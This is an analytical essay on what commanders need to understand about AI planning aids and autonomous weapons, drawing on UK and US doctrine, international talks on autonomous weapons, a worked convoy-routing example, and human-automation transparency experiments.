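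They also trained models on the results of such experiments to predict their own behaviour. Training improved the predictions a great deal, even on conversations from a different source. But when two models were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This is some evidence against the privileged self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues found, since another model could learn as much from the same data. However, the evidence comes from two small models, and predicting an edit's effect after training is a different task from writing a useful explanation.

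### Why the gains differ so much

The reported gains range from zero to more than 30 percentage points, and much of the difference comes from what the predictors started with. Judges who could decline to answer could improve a lot with anything that encouraged them to guess. Predictors who apparently lacked the passage did better with any explanation that quoted it. In the medical cases, predictors already had every fact about both patients, so they mostly learned from an explanation how much weight the model gave each fact, and gains were smaller. In the study of single edits, the predictor had the whole conversation and needed to know only whether one factor made a difference, and the tools did not improve its predictions.

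The predictor's ability matters in the same way. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from explanations, and the other three gained 11 or 12. Without explanations, the weaker predictors often expected an answer to change when it did not, and some of their gain came from correcting this error. A large gain can therefore mean that the explanation was good or that the predictor was poor.

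These comparisons are rough, because the studies also used different kinds of explanation. But they suggest that a test needs several features for its score to reflect knowledge of the system. It should include many cases where the system is wrong, so that a predictor can't score well just by being good at the task. It should compare predictions made with and without the explanation, to allow for mistakes that the predictor and the system share. It should also change the input in ways that matter to the system, and check the predictions by running the system on the changed input. It also helps to substitute an explanation from a different system, which shows how much of the gain any competent explanation would have produced.

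Changed inputs best test whether a predictor has learned about the system when they make its output differ from the correct answer. Suppose someone deletes a bridge from the route-finding program's map while the real bridge stays open. The taxi driver who works out the quickest route will still predict that the program will send people over the bridge, but a driver who knows that the program relies on its map will not.

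### What a score is evidence of

A high score on ordinary cases is good evidence that someone will predict the system well in similar cases, which is enough for many purposes. It is weak evidence that they understand the system, unless they clearly outscored a person who simply does the task. If they also outscored people who know nothing about the system, on inputs chosen to change its outputs, they have probably learned some of what those outputs depend on. This conclusion applies only to the kinds of change tested, and they might still miss a bad output, as the people who priced apartments mostly did.

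A low score is also hard to interpret. The system may be partly random. Mayne and colleagues asked one model the same questions many times, and calculated that a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would still achieve only 78% of the possible improvement. The predictor may also be answering a different question, like the language models that judged the film reviews correctly but scored about 50%. Or they may know some of what the output depends on but not enough to work out the total, as seems to have happened with the hotel reviews. Before concluding that a person with a low score understands nothing about a system, a tester could ask them to change one of its outputs and see what they try.

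## What do doctrine and policy ask commanders to understand?

Armed forces set out what they expect commanders to understand in doctrine, the official guidance on how to plan and run operations. British doctrine requires commanders both to explain events and to anticipate them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Understanding and Decision-making* (JDP 04, 2016) defines understanding as perceiving and interpreting a situation in a way that provides "the context, insight and foresight required for effective decision-making". Insight means knowing why something has happened or is happening, and foresight means being able to anticipate what may happen.

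Suppose a logistics officer notices that convoys crossing a bridge on Thursdays arrive two hours late. The officer can forecast next Thursday's delay but doesn't know whether market traffic or a militia checkpoint causes it. By the Ministry's definition, the officer has some foresight but no insight, and so doesn't yet understand the situation. The officer would need that insight to judge whether moving the convoy to Friday would help, because the move would avoid the market but perhaps not the militia.

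The Ministry admits that foresight "will never be complete". It also warns commanders against claiming afterwards that they "knew" an outcome was inevitable, which it calls a very common mistake.

Its account of how understanding differs from knowledge would exclude the clerk with the table of petrol prices. Someone with only knowledge responds when prompted, whereas someone who understands judges when to use what they know and when not to. They can also transfer it to unfamiliar settings, which takes more than "plugging in" what they learned before. The Ministry's example is Jenny, who can run 100 metres in under six seconds, a claim you might refuse to believe until you learned that she is a cheetah. The Ministry also quotes the philosopher John Dewey, whose view is close to Grimm's map of dependences: to grasp a thing is to see how it works, what causes it, what follows from it and what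 it is good for.

JDP 04 asks commanders and their staffs to understand the situation in which forces operate, including adversaries, allies and local people, and how other groups see events. The Ministry introduces the subject with the official inquiry into the Iraq war, which found that the government had been unprepared for its role there from April 2003. The Ministry also calls understanding "perishable", because situations change.

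The Ministry defines situational awareness as "the understanding of the operational environment" in the context of a commander's task. It adds that a commander who has this awareness knows what has happened and is happening, "but not necessarily why". If understanding requires insight, awareness without insight can't be understanding in the same sense. The Ministry probably uses "understanding" loosely in this definition, since elsewhere it treats situational awareness as something a commander needs before developing understanding.

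### The 2025 command and control concept

JDP 04 appears to still be in force. In January 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence's page for *Understanding and Decision-making (JDP 04)*, which dates from 2010 and last changed in December 2016, carried no withdrawal notice. However, *Developing Command and Control* (2025), the Ministry's newer plan for command and control, does not list JDP 04 among the publications that underpin it. This is weak evidence that the Ministry has changed its mind, because the plan is a concept note, which guides what the armed forces should develop up to about 2030 and does not replace doctrine.

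The Ministry is more pessimistic about explanation in the concept note. It describes complexity as a condition in which many factors, some unknown, interact to create "inherently unknowable outcomes". It thinks a decision-maker in such conditions is unlikely to fully understand the situation and find a solution "through simple causal reasoning". It recommends "probe–sense–respond", in which commanders try something, see what happens and adjust.

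A probe resembles one of Woodward's interventions, because the commander changes something and watches the result. But an enemy may react to the probe, or change something else at the same time for unrelated reasons, so commanders will often be unsure what produced the result. If outcomes really were unknowable, nobody could foresee them, and understanding in the 2016 sense would be impossible. The two documents are more consistent if complexity is a matter of degree, and the Ministry does say that a situation can move into and out of complexity.

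The concept note also covers software that helps people plan, which JDP 04 barely addresses. The Ministry wants AI tools to improve the "speed and quality of human understanding, reasoning, knowledge representation and planning". People are to remain central to command, partly for their judgement and partly because the technology may fail. The note acknowledges that an enemy could deceive the tools, and asks for people who can "critically engage" with new technology.

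In this account, commanders use AI mainly to understand the situation, as a driver uses a gauge to check the fuel. But to tell whether an enemy has deceived the software, a commander also needs to know something about the software, such as which sensors it relies on. The Ministry asks for "appropriate skills" in working with AI, which could range from reading a display to tracing a recommendation back to its sources.

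### Comprehension and projection

The US Army defines understanding without mentioning prediction. Its *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) describes a progression from data through information and knowledge to understanding. Commanders understand a situation when they have combined what they know and applied judgement to comprehend its "inner relationships". The Army treats picturing the desired result and a way to reach it as part of a further activity, visualising.

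The British definition makes foresight part of understanding. The American one seems closer to Grimm's view that prediction is a sign of understanding. The logistics officer would not count as understanding the delays under either definition.

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, gave the best-known account of situation awareness in 1995. She divided it into three levels:

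- perception, or noticing the relevant things around you
- comprehension, or knowing what they mean for your goals
- projection, or anticipating what they will do in the near future

This is much more demanding than the British definition of situational awareness, which includes neither reasons nor forecasts. In one of Endsley's examples, a commander perceives three enemy aircraft close together in a certain place and comprehends what this suggests about their objectives.

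Comprehension improves projection, as Endsley thought, but people can sometimes project without it. An air-defence operator who sees an aircraft at 9,000 metres, descending by 300 metres a minute, can calculate that it will be at 6,000 metres in ten minutes without knowing whether it is a bomber or an airliner coming in to land. The calculation will fail if the aircraft levels off to wait for a runway, but an operator who recognised it as an airliner might have expected it to do so.

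Comprehension in her sense isn't quite the insight that British doctrine demands, either. An operator who recognises the airliner knows what it means for the task, which is that nobody should shoot at it, but may not know why it is 50 kilometres off its usual route.

Endsley also devised a way to test the levels separately. Experimenters stop a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask separate questions about what was on them, what it meant and what would happen next. They then compare the answers with the simulation's records. A single score for predictions would not show whether someone who failed had misread the screen or misunderstood what was on it.

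Many failures in real operations occur before comprehension begins. In 1996 Debra Jones and Endsley classified the situation awareness errors in aviation incident reports. About three-quarters were failures to perceive something, often because nobody was looking at it, and about a fifth were failures to comprehend. Very few were only failures to project what would happen next. This fits the apartment-pricing experiments, where attention seemed to matter more than understanding the model.

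### What a machine will do, and why

In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel similarly distinguished between predicting what a military AI system will do and understanding why it does it. He noted that people on all sides of the debate about autonomous weapons wanted both predictability and understandability but often failed to distinguish them.

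He also distinguished several meanings of predictability. Engineers may mean that a system performs as well in the field as it did in testing. If a target-recognition program correctly labelled 99% of test images and field conditions are the same, a commander can expect about ten mistakes in every thousand images but can't say which images the program will mislabel.

A commander may want to predict a system's particular actions, but this is often impossible even when nothing goes wrong. For example, someone who sends a drone to explore a tunnel can't say where it will turn, because nobody knows the tunnel's layout. People may also care how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

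The drone shows why we have to specify the input when we talk about predicting a system's outputs. An operator might know exactly how the drone would behave at any given junction but not where it will be in five minutes. Even when a weapon is easy to understand, its effects can be very hard to foresee. Soldiers understand that an old-fashioned anti-tank mine explodes under a heavy enough vehicle, and they can predict what it will do if a tank or a bicycle passes over it, but not what will pass over it next month.

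Holland Michel argues that a system's understandability depends on the person as well as the machine. An engineer with a week to study a system may understand it when a tired operator with thirty seconds to decide does not. Holland Michel treats understandability and predictability as distinct but connected, because someone who knows how a system works can better predict when it will fail.

### National rules for military AI

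*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published by the British government in 2022, sets out five principles for military AI. One is that AI systems and their outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Under the accompanying guidance, the right level of understanding depends on the person's role. This may include knowing a system's purpose and limitations, when not to use it, and how it can fail.

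A person could learn most of this by becoming very good at predicting the system, including its mistakes. The guidance also acknowledges that some systems are hard to explain fully, and allows people to audit "either the systems or their outputs". An auditor who examined only the outputs would learn how often and in which kinds of cases the system was wrong, but might not learn why. The principle therefore seems to allow prediction to replace explanation in some roles, though the word "appropriately" leaves open which ones.

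The Ministry's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), turns the five principles into requirements for projects and makes particular officials responsible for meeting them. Both documents apply to military AI generally, so they cover a program that ranks supply routes as well as one that steers a missile.

The United States has a separate rule for weapons, Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and testing must show that a weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. Training must also enable commanders and operators to understand how the weapon's autonomy works, what it can do and what its limits are.

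Predicting the weapon's behaviour in familiar conditions wouldn't be enough to meet these requirements, because an enemy will try to create unfamiliar ones. A commander who knows that a weapon recognises tanks by their heat can ask what will happen if the enemy covers the tanks or heats decoys. A commander who has only watched the weapon succeed in exercises may not think to ask. But the directive doesn't require anyone to be able to explain each choice of target.

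In 2023 the US State Department launched a legally non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries have endorsed. It is less detailed but broader, covering decision-support software as well as weapons. Endorsing states agree to train people who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements in context. They also aim to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

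### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain (*ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems*, 2022). Its later paper on these weapons and humanitarian law, dated December 2025 (ICRC, 2026), uses "or" instead of "and", referring to weapons whose "functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained".

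The change from "and" to "or" affects whether prediction would be enough for a weapon to avoid the ban. Under the earlier wording, a weapon has to pass all three tests, so the ban would cover one whose effects people could predict but not explain. Read literally, the later wording bans only weapons that fail all three tests, so it would not cover a predictable weapon that nobody could explain. The ICRC is very unlikely to have meant this. It also added "functioning" to "effects", which broadens the rule. In its August 2026 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the ICRC urged states to keep requirements for both explainability and predictability.

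None of these phrases specifies who must understand the weapon. A weapon might still pass if its designers understand it but the commander who launches it does not.

That working paper was a contribution to the main international talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By late 2026 the talks had produced an agreed list of elements for possible rules, but no treaty and no commitment to negotiate one. The countries' expert group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The group adopted the report by consensus and left open what kind of instrument the elements might become, according to a United Nations transcript.

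Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't fully reflect the progress states had made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In November, the Convention's Review Conference agreed only to hold more talks, and states left undecided whether any future measures would be legally binding. Opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

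UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new draft of the report circulated on 3 September, the day before negotiators adopted it. The earlier drafts therefore show what many states were ready to require, which may not be exactly what they all finally accepted.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, would prohibit states from using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. States should also ensure that those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. Suggested measures include limits on the types of target, the area, the length of the operation and the number of attacks.

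These restrictions can make a weapon's effects more predictable without anyone understanding the weapon better. Suppose a commander confines a weapon to a five-kilometre stretch of sea for an hour and limits it to two attacks. The commander knows that it will strike at most twice, and only within that area, without knowing how it distinguishes a warship from a trawler. This limits the harm, but to judge whether the attack would be lawful, the commander also has to know whether trawlers are likely to be there and how the weapon would respond to them.

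The ICRC gives the related example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. A weapon could attack the bus exactly as its operators predicted and still kill civilians because the soldiers had already left. Predicting the weapon's output correctly doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is about who is on the bus. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks and warships, which are much less likely to become civilian objects before the strike.

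Under the December draft, states should also ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and its anticipated effects "in different circumstances". They should do this by testing the weapon in realistic simulations and training its operators and those in the chain of command, and they should also provide understandable interfaces. The requirement partly covers what-if questions, because foreseeing effects in different circumstances involves answering a wider range of questions than ordinary use would raise. But someone could meet it by remembering how the weapon performed in each kind of test.

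By July 2026 the draft had become more demanding. The ICRC describes the new version as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The explainability requirement would be redundant if prediction were enough.

### Weapons and planning aids

Nearly all the detailed wording applies to weapons. In the table, "planning aids" means software that draws up or ranks options for a person to choose from.

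| Text | Who must understand | What they must understand | Would prediction be enough? | Does it cover planning aids? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDP 04 (2016) | Commanders and staff | The situation | No, they also need to know why | Only indirectly, as sources of information |
| ADP 6-0 (2019) | Commanders and staff | Relationships within the situation | No | Only indirectly |
| UK AI principles (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | "Relevant individuals" | AI systems and their outputs | In some roles, if it includes failures | Yes |
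| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators | How a weapon's autonomy functions, and its limits | Not in familiar conditions alone | No |
| US-led declaration (2023) | People who use AI or approve its use | Capabilities and limitations | Probably | Yes |
| GGE on LAWS draft (2025) | Operators and the chain of command | Capabilities, limitations and effects | Largely | No |
| ICRC position (2025) | Nobody in particular | Functioning and effects | No, on the likeliest reading | No |

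The draft from the UN talks describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. This excludes a planning aid that proposes a target and waits for an officer to approve it, because the approval is a human intervention. The planning aid is excluded even if the officer approves every proposal within seconds and has no idea how it chose them. States would have to ensure that people understood the limits of a weapon that attacked by itself, but these rules would not require the officer to understand the planning aid.

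British policy fills part of this gap, since its principles apply to both the program and each of its outputs. An officer who approves a proposed target is surely a "relevant individual", but the principles don't settle whether that officer needs to know why the program proposed this target or only how often its proposals are wrong.

The American-led declaration also covers the planning program, but approving a system for use is different from approving a plan it produces. A general might understand the program's limitations well enough to let a headquarters use it. A colonel there later has to choose between three routes that the program has ranked. The colonel would know from training in the program's general limitations that its rankings are sometimes wrong when reports are out of date, but not whether this ranking is wrong.

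## What understanding does approving a machine's options require?

An invented case shows what an officer would need to know beyond a planning aid's general limitations. A convoy has to deliver medical supplies by dawn, and the aid scores each route by a formula:

score = 0.6 × chance of arriving on time + 0.4 × chance of no losses

| Route | Chance of arriving on time | Chance of no losses | Score |
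|---|---|---|---|
| North, if its bridge stands | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| North, if its bridge is down | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| South | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| East | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

These routes are machine-framed options, meaning a set of choices, usually ranked, that software has drawn up for a person to choose from. If *p* is the probability that the bridge stands, North's expected score is

0.86*p* + 0.44(1 − *p*) = 0.44 + 0.42*p*

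This equals South's 0.74 when *p* = 0.30/0.42, or about 0.71. North should therefore rank first only if the probability that the bridge stands is higher than that.

### Two officers and a damaged bridge

Captain Hall has used the aid for months. It has put North first every night, and he can predict that it will again. Captain Reed has never tried to guess what the aid will recommend, but she knows about the 0.71.

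At nine in the evening, a patrol reports that artillery has hit the bridge. The aid's latest information about the bridge is a photograph from noon, so it still scores North 0.86 and ranks it first, as Hall predicted. Nothing on the screen looks odd to him, and he approves North. If he has heard the patrol's report, he may hesitate, but he can't tell how much it should count, so he can only ignore either the report or the aid.

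Reed asks the engineers how likely it is that loaded trucks can still cross, since many bridges survive a hit. If they say 80%, North scores 0.78 and is still the best of the three. If they say 50%, North scores 0.65 and she chooses South. The engineers only need to tell her whether the probability is above or below 0.71.

She can also work out whether it is worth sending a drone to look. Suppose the engineers say there is a 60% chance that she can take North. Without the drone she would take South, which has a value of 0.74. With it, she would take North at 0.86 if she can and South otherwise, which averages 0.81, so the drone adds about 0.07. If waiting for it lowers every route's chance of arriving on time by 0.1, the delay lowers each route's value by 0.06, and sending the drone is barely worthwhile.

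One reasonable test of whether approving a plan is a decision about that plan is whether the officer would have chosen differently if the facts in its favour had been different. Reed would have, but Hall would have approved North even if the bridge had collapsed. Hall made his real decision months ago, when he came to trust the aid. That decision may have been sensible, but tonight he only acted on it and did not decide which road to take.

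### Five candidate requirements

A rule might require an officer in Hall and Reed's position to have five kinds of knowledge. Hall and Reed have two of them, since they can predict the aid's outputs and answer what-if questions about its ranking. The other three are predicting an option's effects, knowing why the aid chose it over its rivals, and knowing how the software works. Each of these three might help with the bridge but still not reveal a better route that the aid left out. Suppose there is such a route, a dirt track called West. The aid discards unpaved roads before it ranks anything, so it never scores West. In dry weather, West has a 0.8 chance of getting the convoy there on time and a 0.9 chance of no losses, so it would score 0.84.

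Predicting the aid's output didn't help Hall because his forecast matched the aid's mistake. An officer who had expected the aid to switch to South would have made a worse prediction, but she would probably have chosen better, because seeing North at the top would have surprised her and led her to ask why. Hall could also predict the list correctly every night for a year without learning that the West track exists.

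Effect prediction would have prevented the mistake without any knowledge of the aid, because an officer who can predict what will happen to the convoy on each road knows that the trucks will get stuck at a broken bridge. But she can't tell why the aid's output differs from her prediction. Its data may be out of date, or may include a newer report than hers that engineers have laid a temporary span. She might think of West, because she can see that even on South the convoy has a 30% chance of arriving late, which gives her a reason to look for a better route. However, she could predict perfectly what would happen on the three listed routes and still never consider a fourth.

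What-if answers helped Reed with the bridge, and they also reveal a choice hidden in the formula. With the bridge down, South leads East by only 0.02. If the aid gave punctuality a weight below 0.5 instead of 0.6, East would come first. Choosing between them therefore depends mostly on how much a late delivery matters compared with lost trucks, and a commander should make that judgement. An officer who doesn't know that the ranking depends on the weights has left it to whoever set them.

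But Reed's threshold depends on which roads are on the list. If West were included, North would have to beat 0.84, which would require the bridge to stand with a probability above 0.95. Her threshold of 0.71 was correct for comparing North with South, but too low for choosing a road because it didn't account for West. She could discover West by asking what the aid would recommend if it kept unpaved roads, but she would first have to know that it discards them.

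Some writers want the software to give reasons. Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, in February 2026, suggests that a system that labels a vehicle hostile should also show what contributed to the label, such as the vehicle's movements or radio emissions. Commanders could then check the system's assumptions against their own understanding of the situation. For the convoy, the reason might be "North is faster than South and no more dangerous". This would help Hall only if it also mentioned the bridge, because North really is faster according to the noon photograph. Such reasons compare North with the other listed routes, so they don't mention West. They do describe what a better option would be, a road about as fast as North that doesn't need the bridge, and someone who knows the area might then remember the track.

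Knowledge of the software's workings is the only one of the five that would show directly that the list is incomplete. A technician would know that the aid discards unpaved roads and that patrol reports don't reach it until a clerk types them in. But the technician wouldn't know whether any of the discarded roads was any good, though a local driver would. And if West were missing from the map, even perfect knowledge of the program wouldn't reveal the omission.

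### How far under the hood?

A commander could need to understand much less than a technician does. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, asks whether a commander has to understand how each node of a system connects to the others, and for which uses that would be possible or necessary. She expects the demands to be strictest where software supports decisions about using force. She also notes that a neural network is commonly explained by building a simpler model that imitates its outputs. Critics have called the result "ersatz understanding", because the simpler model may not match what happens inside the network. This would matter for Reed if her 0.71 came from such a model. It would be safer to run the real program with the probability of the bridge standing set to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and see where the ranking changes.

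Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, want armed forces to know how their AI systems work. They work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry and draw on their own research into mission planning. One method they describe improves a plan by trial and error, using a statistical model to estimate results between trials. That model usually assumes smoothness, meaning that a small change in conditions produces a small change in results, but many changes in war are large.

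Suppose, for example, that the aid has data only for a sound bridge, where North scores 0.86, and for one that has lost a fifth of its strength, where North scores 0.84. If it extrapolates in a straight line to a bridge at half strength, it will give North 0.81. But if a bridge at half strength can't carry a loaded truck, the true score is 0.44. The aid would then make a bad recommendation even with fresh data, and Reed's threshold wouldn't help unless she also knew not to trust the score for a damaged bridge.

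This is a good argument that someone must know how the model works, but a weaker one that the approving officer must. She could learn everything relevant from one line in the manual, "scores for damaged bridges are unreliable", if somebody had understood the model well enough to write it. Lindelauf and Meerveld mostly discuss what the organisation should know and leave open what type and level of explanation a commander needs.

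### Pilots with a route-planning aid

An officer can have the right information and still not use it. In the closest experiment to the convoy case, from the early 1990s, Smith, McCoy and colleagues had thirty airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather with a computer's help (*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*). Ten pilots could only sketch routes on a map, and the computer then calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask it for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer started every case by showing a route it had chosen. All thirty could therefore ask what-if questions.

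On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer first suggested a route between two severe storms that could easily grow together. The suggestion was poor because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the three designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor route.

Comparing alternatives did not always protect the pilots. On this flight, those who began with a suggestion were more likely than the others to explore very different routes around the storms. Several found the more sensible western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence over its last third, then accepted the computer's eastern route by default. One of them later admitted that he preferred the western route. The what-if tools couldn't correct the underlying mistake because they used the same forecast as the suggestion. Reed would have the same problem if she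 asked the aid how long North would take without first telling it about the bridge.

The suggestions also affected how closely pilots looked at the map. On another flight, those who had to sketch a route zoomed in to draw it, saw how close it passed to a storm, and thought about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten chose a wider detour than the computer's, and only two chose the computer's route. Most of the other pilots glanced at the suggested line on the national map and accepted it.

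But a machine can also supply an option that people miss. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten pilots without suggestions went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and added eight minutes. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot working without suggestions chose a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route. An officer who refused to look at the aid's list might do no better than these pilots. It seems best to sketch some routes first and then compare them with the computer's.

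### Accepting and rejecting a recommended plan

Later researchers studied how much a program should reveal about its recommendations. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct several kinds of uncrewed vehicle with a software agent's help, and varied how much of its reasoning the agent showed. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which covers two such interfaces, reports that when the agent revealed more, people and agents performed better together and people were better at judging when to trust the agent. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes studies in which people more often accepted correct proposals and rejected incorrect ones when the agent revealed more.

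Newer experiments support the gain in acceptances more than the gain in rejections. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 150 missions. A program recommended one as Plan A and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed something that would affect a vehicle, such as rain on its path, or had miscalculated the effect. A sparse display showed only the importance of speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. A detailed one showed how the program had scored each vehicle, including which conditions it had allowed for. If the program had missed the rain, the graph had no rain symbol, much as the damage to the bridge is missing from the aid's data.

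In the first experiment, with 73 students, people accepted 92% of good plans with the detailed display and 88% with the sparse one. They were no better at rejecting bad plans. Psychologists separate people's sensitivity, or how well they tell good plans from bad, from their bias towards agreeing:

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
bias = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of good plans that someone accepts, *F* is the share of bad ones, and *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A more negative bias means more readiness to agree. For example, someone who accepts 88% of good plans and 30% of bad ones has a sensitivity of 1.70 and a bias of −0.33. If a fuller display leads her to accept 92% of the good plans and 40% of the bad, her bias becomes −0.58 and her sensitivity falls only slightly, to 1.66. Over 50 missions, ten of which have bad plans, she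 would accept one or two more good plans and one more bad one.

In the first experiment, the detailed display moved the average bias from −0.30 to −0.48 without a measurable change in sensitivity. In the second, with 88 students, people again accepted more good plans but were no better at rejecting bad ones. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments from their research programme, the detailed display did improve sensitivity, speed up correct decisions and lower people's workload, but the gain came from accepting good plans. People still didn't reject bad plans more often, and they were more inclined to agree. In a meta-analysis cited in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, transparency likewise improved accuracy and made people more dependent on automation.

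When the students could choose whether to see the details, they looked on only about 41% of missions, even though the only drawback was the effort. Twelve people in the first experiment and 21 in the second never asked for them. People asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but hardly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of those missions, against 37% of the others). An earlier study with a similar task found that higher stakes made people check more and reject more bad advice, so the evidence on stakes is mixed. The main finding of *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, from 131 students, is that transparency helped and information about the program's confidence didn't, so that information is no substitute for the details.

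Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested the effects of a program's recommendations separately from those of showing details of its calculations. Their 142 students made half their choices with a recommendation and half without. They chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without. The program's recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, so the students and the program did better together than either did alone. Seeing the details raised accuracy only when a recommendation came with them. But students were worse at noticing errors in the details when they had a recommendation, at 93%, compared with 94% without. The difference is tiny, though it is in the same direction as the pilots' behaviour.

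These were students with a few hours' practice, and practice seems to matter. In Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment, people who used the detailed display in their last block were better at telling good plans from bad than people who used the sparse one last. A trained officer might therefore gain more from the detailed display than the students did on average. In these experiments, anyone could also see the errors by comparing the graph with the map. Both possible vehicles were always shown, so the experiments didn't test whether anyone would notice a third that had been left out.

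### Would a good test record be enough?

A critic could accept all this and conclude that officers should study the aid less and its test results more. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether good test results are enough if nobody knows how a system turns inputs into outputs. He worries that the system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, which could lead to disastrous answers later. But he also thinks commanders may assume that the systems their state issues are lawful to use within the limits set out in the accompanying documents. He applies this to software that supports human decisions as well as to autonomous weapons.

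Test results are often a good reason to follow advice. Suppose that accepting a bad plan does harm *C* and rejecting a good one does harm *R*. An officer who knows only the aid's record should accept its plan when the chance that it is good exceeds *C*/(*C* + *R*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and an aid that is right 80% of the time meets it. If accepting a bad plan is nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the threshold rises to 90% and the same aid falls short. Boothby similarly expects the required level of trust to rise with the consequences of error. On his scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a ten.

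Confirming a lower failure rate takes more tests. A system that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 tests in a row about 5% of the time, so it takes roughly 300 tests without a failure to be reasonably sure that the failure rate is below 1%. To be as sure that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The tests must also resemble the conditions of use, which an enemy has an incentive to change.

The more immediate difficulty is that an average record can hide the bad nights. Suppose the aid picks the best listed route on 95% of nights when its data are fresh but only 40% when they are stale, and they are stale one night in twenty. Its overall record is

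0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.92

Hall has good reason to rely on the 92% if that is all he knows. Anyone who knows that the photograph is from noon and that artillery has since hit the bridge should use the 40%. In his Lieber Institute essay, Boothby wants testers to check that a system will warn its operator when it isn't working as designed. No such warning would appear here, because the aid is working as designed on old data. Boothby also recognises this kind of failure, in which a system performs a task incorrectly while doing what its designers intended.

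Tested reliability is therefore enough when the stakes are moderate and tonight doesn't differ from the tests in any relevant way. But the officer still has to know which differences would be relevant, a modest what-if question about the aid that Hall can't answer.

### Dog handlers and staff officers

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, makes the most developed case for prediction over explanation. He argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and fix systems. Soldiers in combat have little time to read them, and a bad explanation can mislead. In one example he cites, the parts of a picture highlighted to show why a program labelled it a husky looked almost the same as those meant to show why it could be a flute. He also fears that officials will treat explainability as a formality, and then hand systems to people who haven't trained with them.

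Wood's model of a good user is a dog handler. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but its handler can predict its behavior better than an animal psychologist who knows more about dogs in general. Wood distinguishes six ways that his dog, Buddy, sniffs, including one for possible food and another for food that Buddy knows is there. He could describe the second as faster and more frantic, but this would mean little to someone who didn't know how Buddy usually sniffs.

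This argument is persuasive about dogs and partly persuasive about planning aids. Wood's handler knows when the dog will misbehave and acts accordingly, which is much better than Hall's habit. Wood cares whether we can predict what a system will do given various inputs, and that covers many what-if questions. If Hall had seen the aid ignore five fresh patrol reports, he would expect it to ignore a sixth without needing anyone to explain the program to him.

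The comparison is weaker when the machine offers a judgement for someone to adopt. Buddy's handler can check for food on the ground by looking, but an officer can't tell by looking at the road whether North is the best route, which is why she has an aid. If Hall knew when the aid tends to be unreliable, he could tell that its advice is doubtful tonight, but he'd still need to know which of the other roads to take.

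Wood's example of a disaster supports both sides. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, and argues that explaining the system's processes wouldn't have helped. He may well be right. In the convoy case, too, getting the patrol's report to the right person matters more than teaching her how the software works. But once she has the report, she has to know how it affects the ranking.

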